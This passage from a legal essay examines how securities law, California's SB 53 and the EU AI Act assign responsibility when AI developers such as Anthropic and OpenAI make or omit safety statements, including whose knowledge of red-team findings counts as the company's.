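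These rules became more important for Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. Any opinion about safety in its registration statement is subject to section 11. Its system cards and its chief executive's essays are not part of that document, but investors can sue for fraud over public statements that affect the share price. They would have to prove scienter, so a court would again have to decide whose state of mind counts. Several appeals courts have applied the *Omnicare* reasoning about opinions to such fraud claims.

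Suppose that Anthropic told investors it believed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It could fairly safely leave out METR's reservations about a similar claim, because METR's October review was public. It would be harder to judge whether it could also leave out the examples that had lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, which were withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report. A court would ask whether those examples conflicted with what a reasonable investor would understand from the word "believed", and whether they were important enough to affect an investment.

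Publishing internal disagreement therefore gives a company some legal protection. For example, Anthropic disclosed how its staff had first answered the survey about Claude Opus 4.6. It would be hard for investors to claim that the company hid those answers, though they could still dispute how it interpreted them.

### Published frameworks in California and the EU

Laws written for AI developers deal with safety statements more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons. Failing to follow a published framework can now break the law, whereas before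 it only broke a promise.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is small for companies of this size.

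SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't specify whose good faith counts. In the invented case, the chief executive was honest, but a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on a two-page summary when telling the public that no flaw was known. That question, much like Bant's model, shifts the focus from what he believed to how the company passes on bad news.

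SB 53 also makes it harder for executives to remain ignorant. A large developer must give employees who work on the most serious safety incidents an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a tester saw the false sentence and reported it, the officers and directors would know within about three months, and their knowledge would count as the company's even under *Tesco*.

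OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one SB 53 requires, and says its *Preparedness Framework* sometimes goes further than the law (OpenAI). A breach of the *Preparedness Framework* is therefore not automatically a breach of SB 53. But if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed that framework, the claim could still be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

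In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. The code asks signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe risks. Somebody, such as a board committee, must oversee the company's risk management. Executives must own and manage the risks. Others, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor that work, and somebody such as the head of internal audit must independently check that it is adequate. Allocating these responsibilities makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody was responsible for catching the omitted flaw, though it does not settle whose knowledge counts as the company's.

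The company responsible for a model may also vary by jurisdiction. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. In the EU, the provider of OpenAI's models is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose own board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. The safety committee that reviews material changes to the framework belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. A statement that "OpenAI knew" something could therefore refer to any of these three legal persons.

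Suppose red-teamers employed by the American company found a flaw, and the Irish company told European officials it knew of none. Courts treat companies in the same group as separate, so the testers' knowledge would not automatically be attributed to the Irish company. It might be attributed if the American company had tested the model as the Irish company's agent. Bant argues that a group can also work as one coordinated system, which usually reveals the parent company's intentions. On that view, a court could hold the parent directly responsible for arranging matters so that the Irish board never saw the test results.

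OpenAI also commits to updating its report on a model covered by the EU rules if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. A newly discovered way around the safeguards could undermine it. The commitment would work best if the testers' grounds for that belief counted as the company's, because the Irish board might not hear of the flaw for months.

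Neither regime has had long to build an enforcement record. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, so the group's accusation does not count as enforcement.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for negligent as well as intentional breaches. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company whose Irish board never asked to see the red team's report could therefore be fined even if nobody in Dublin knew about the flaw.
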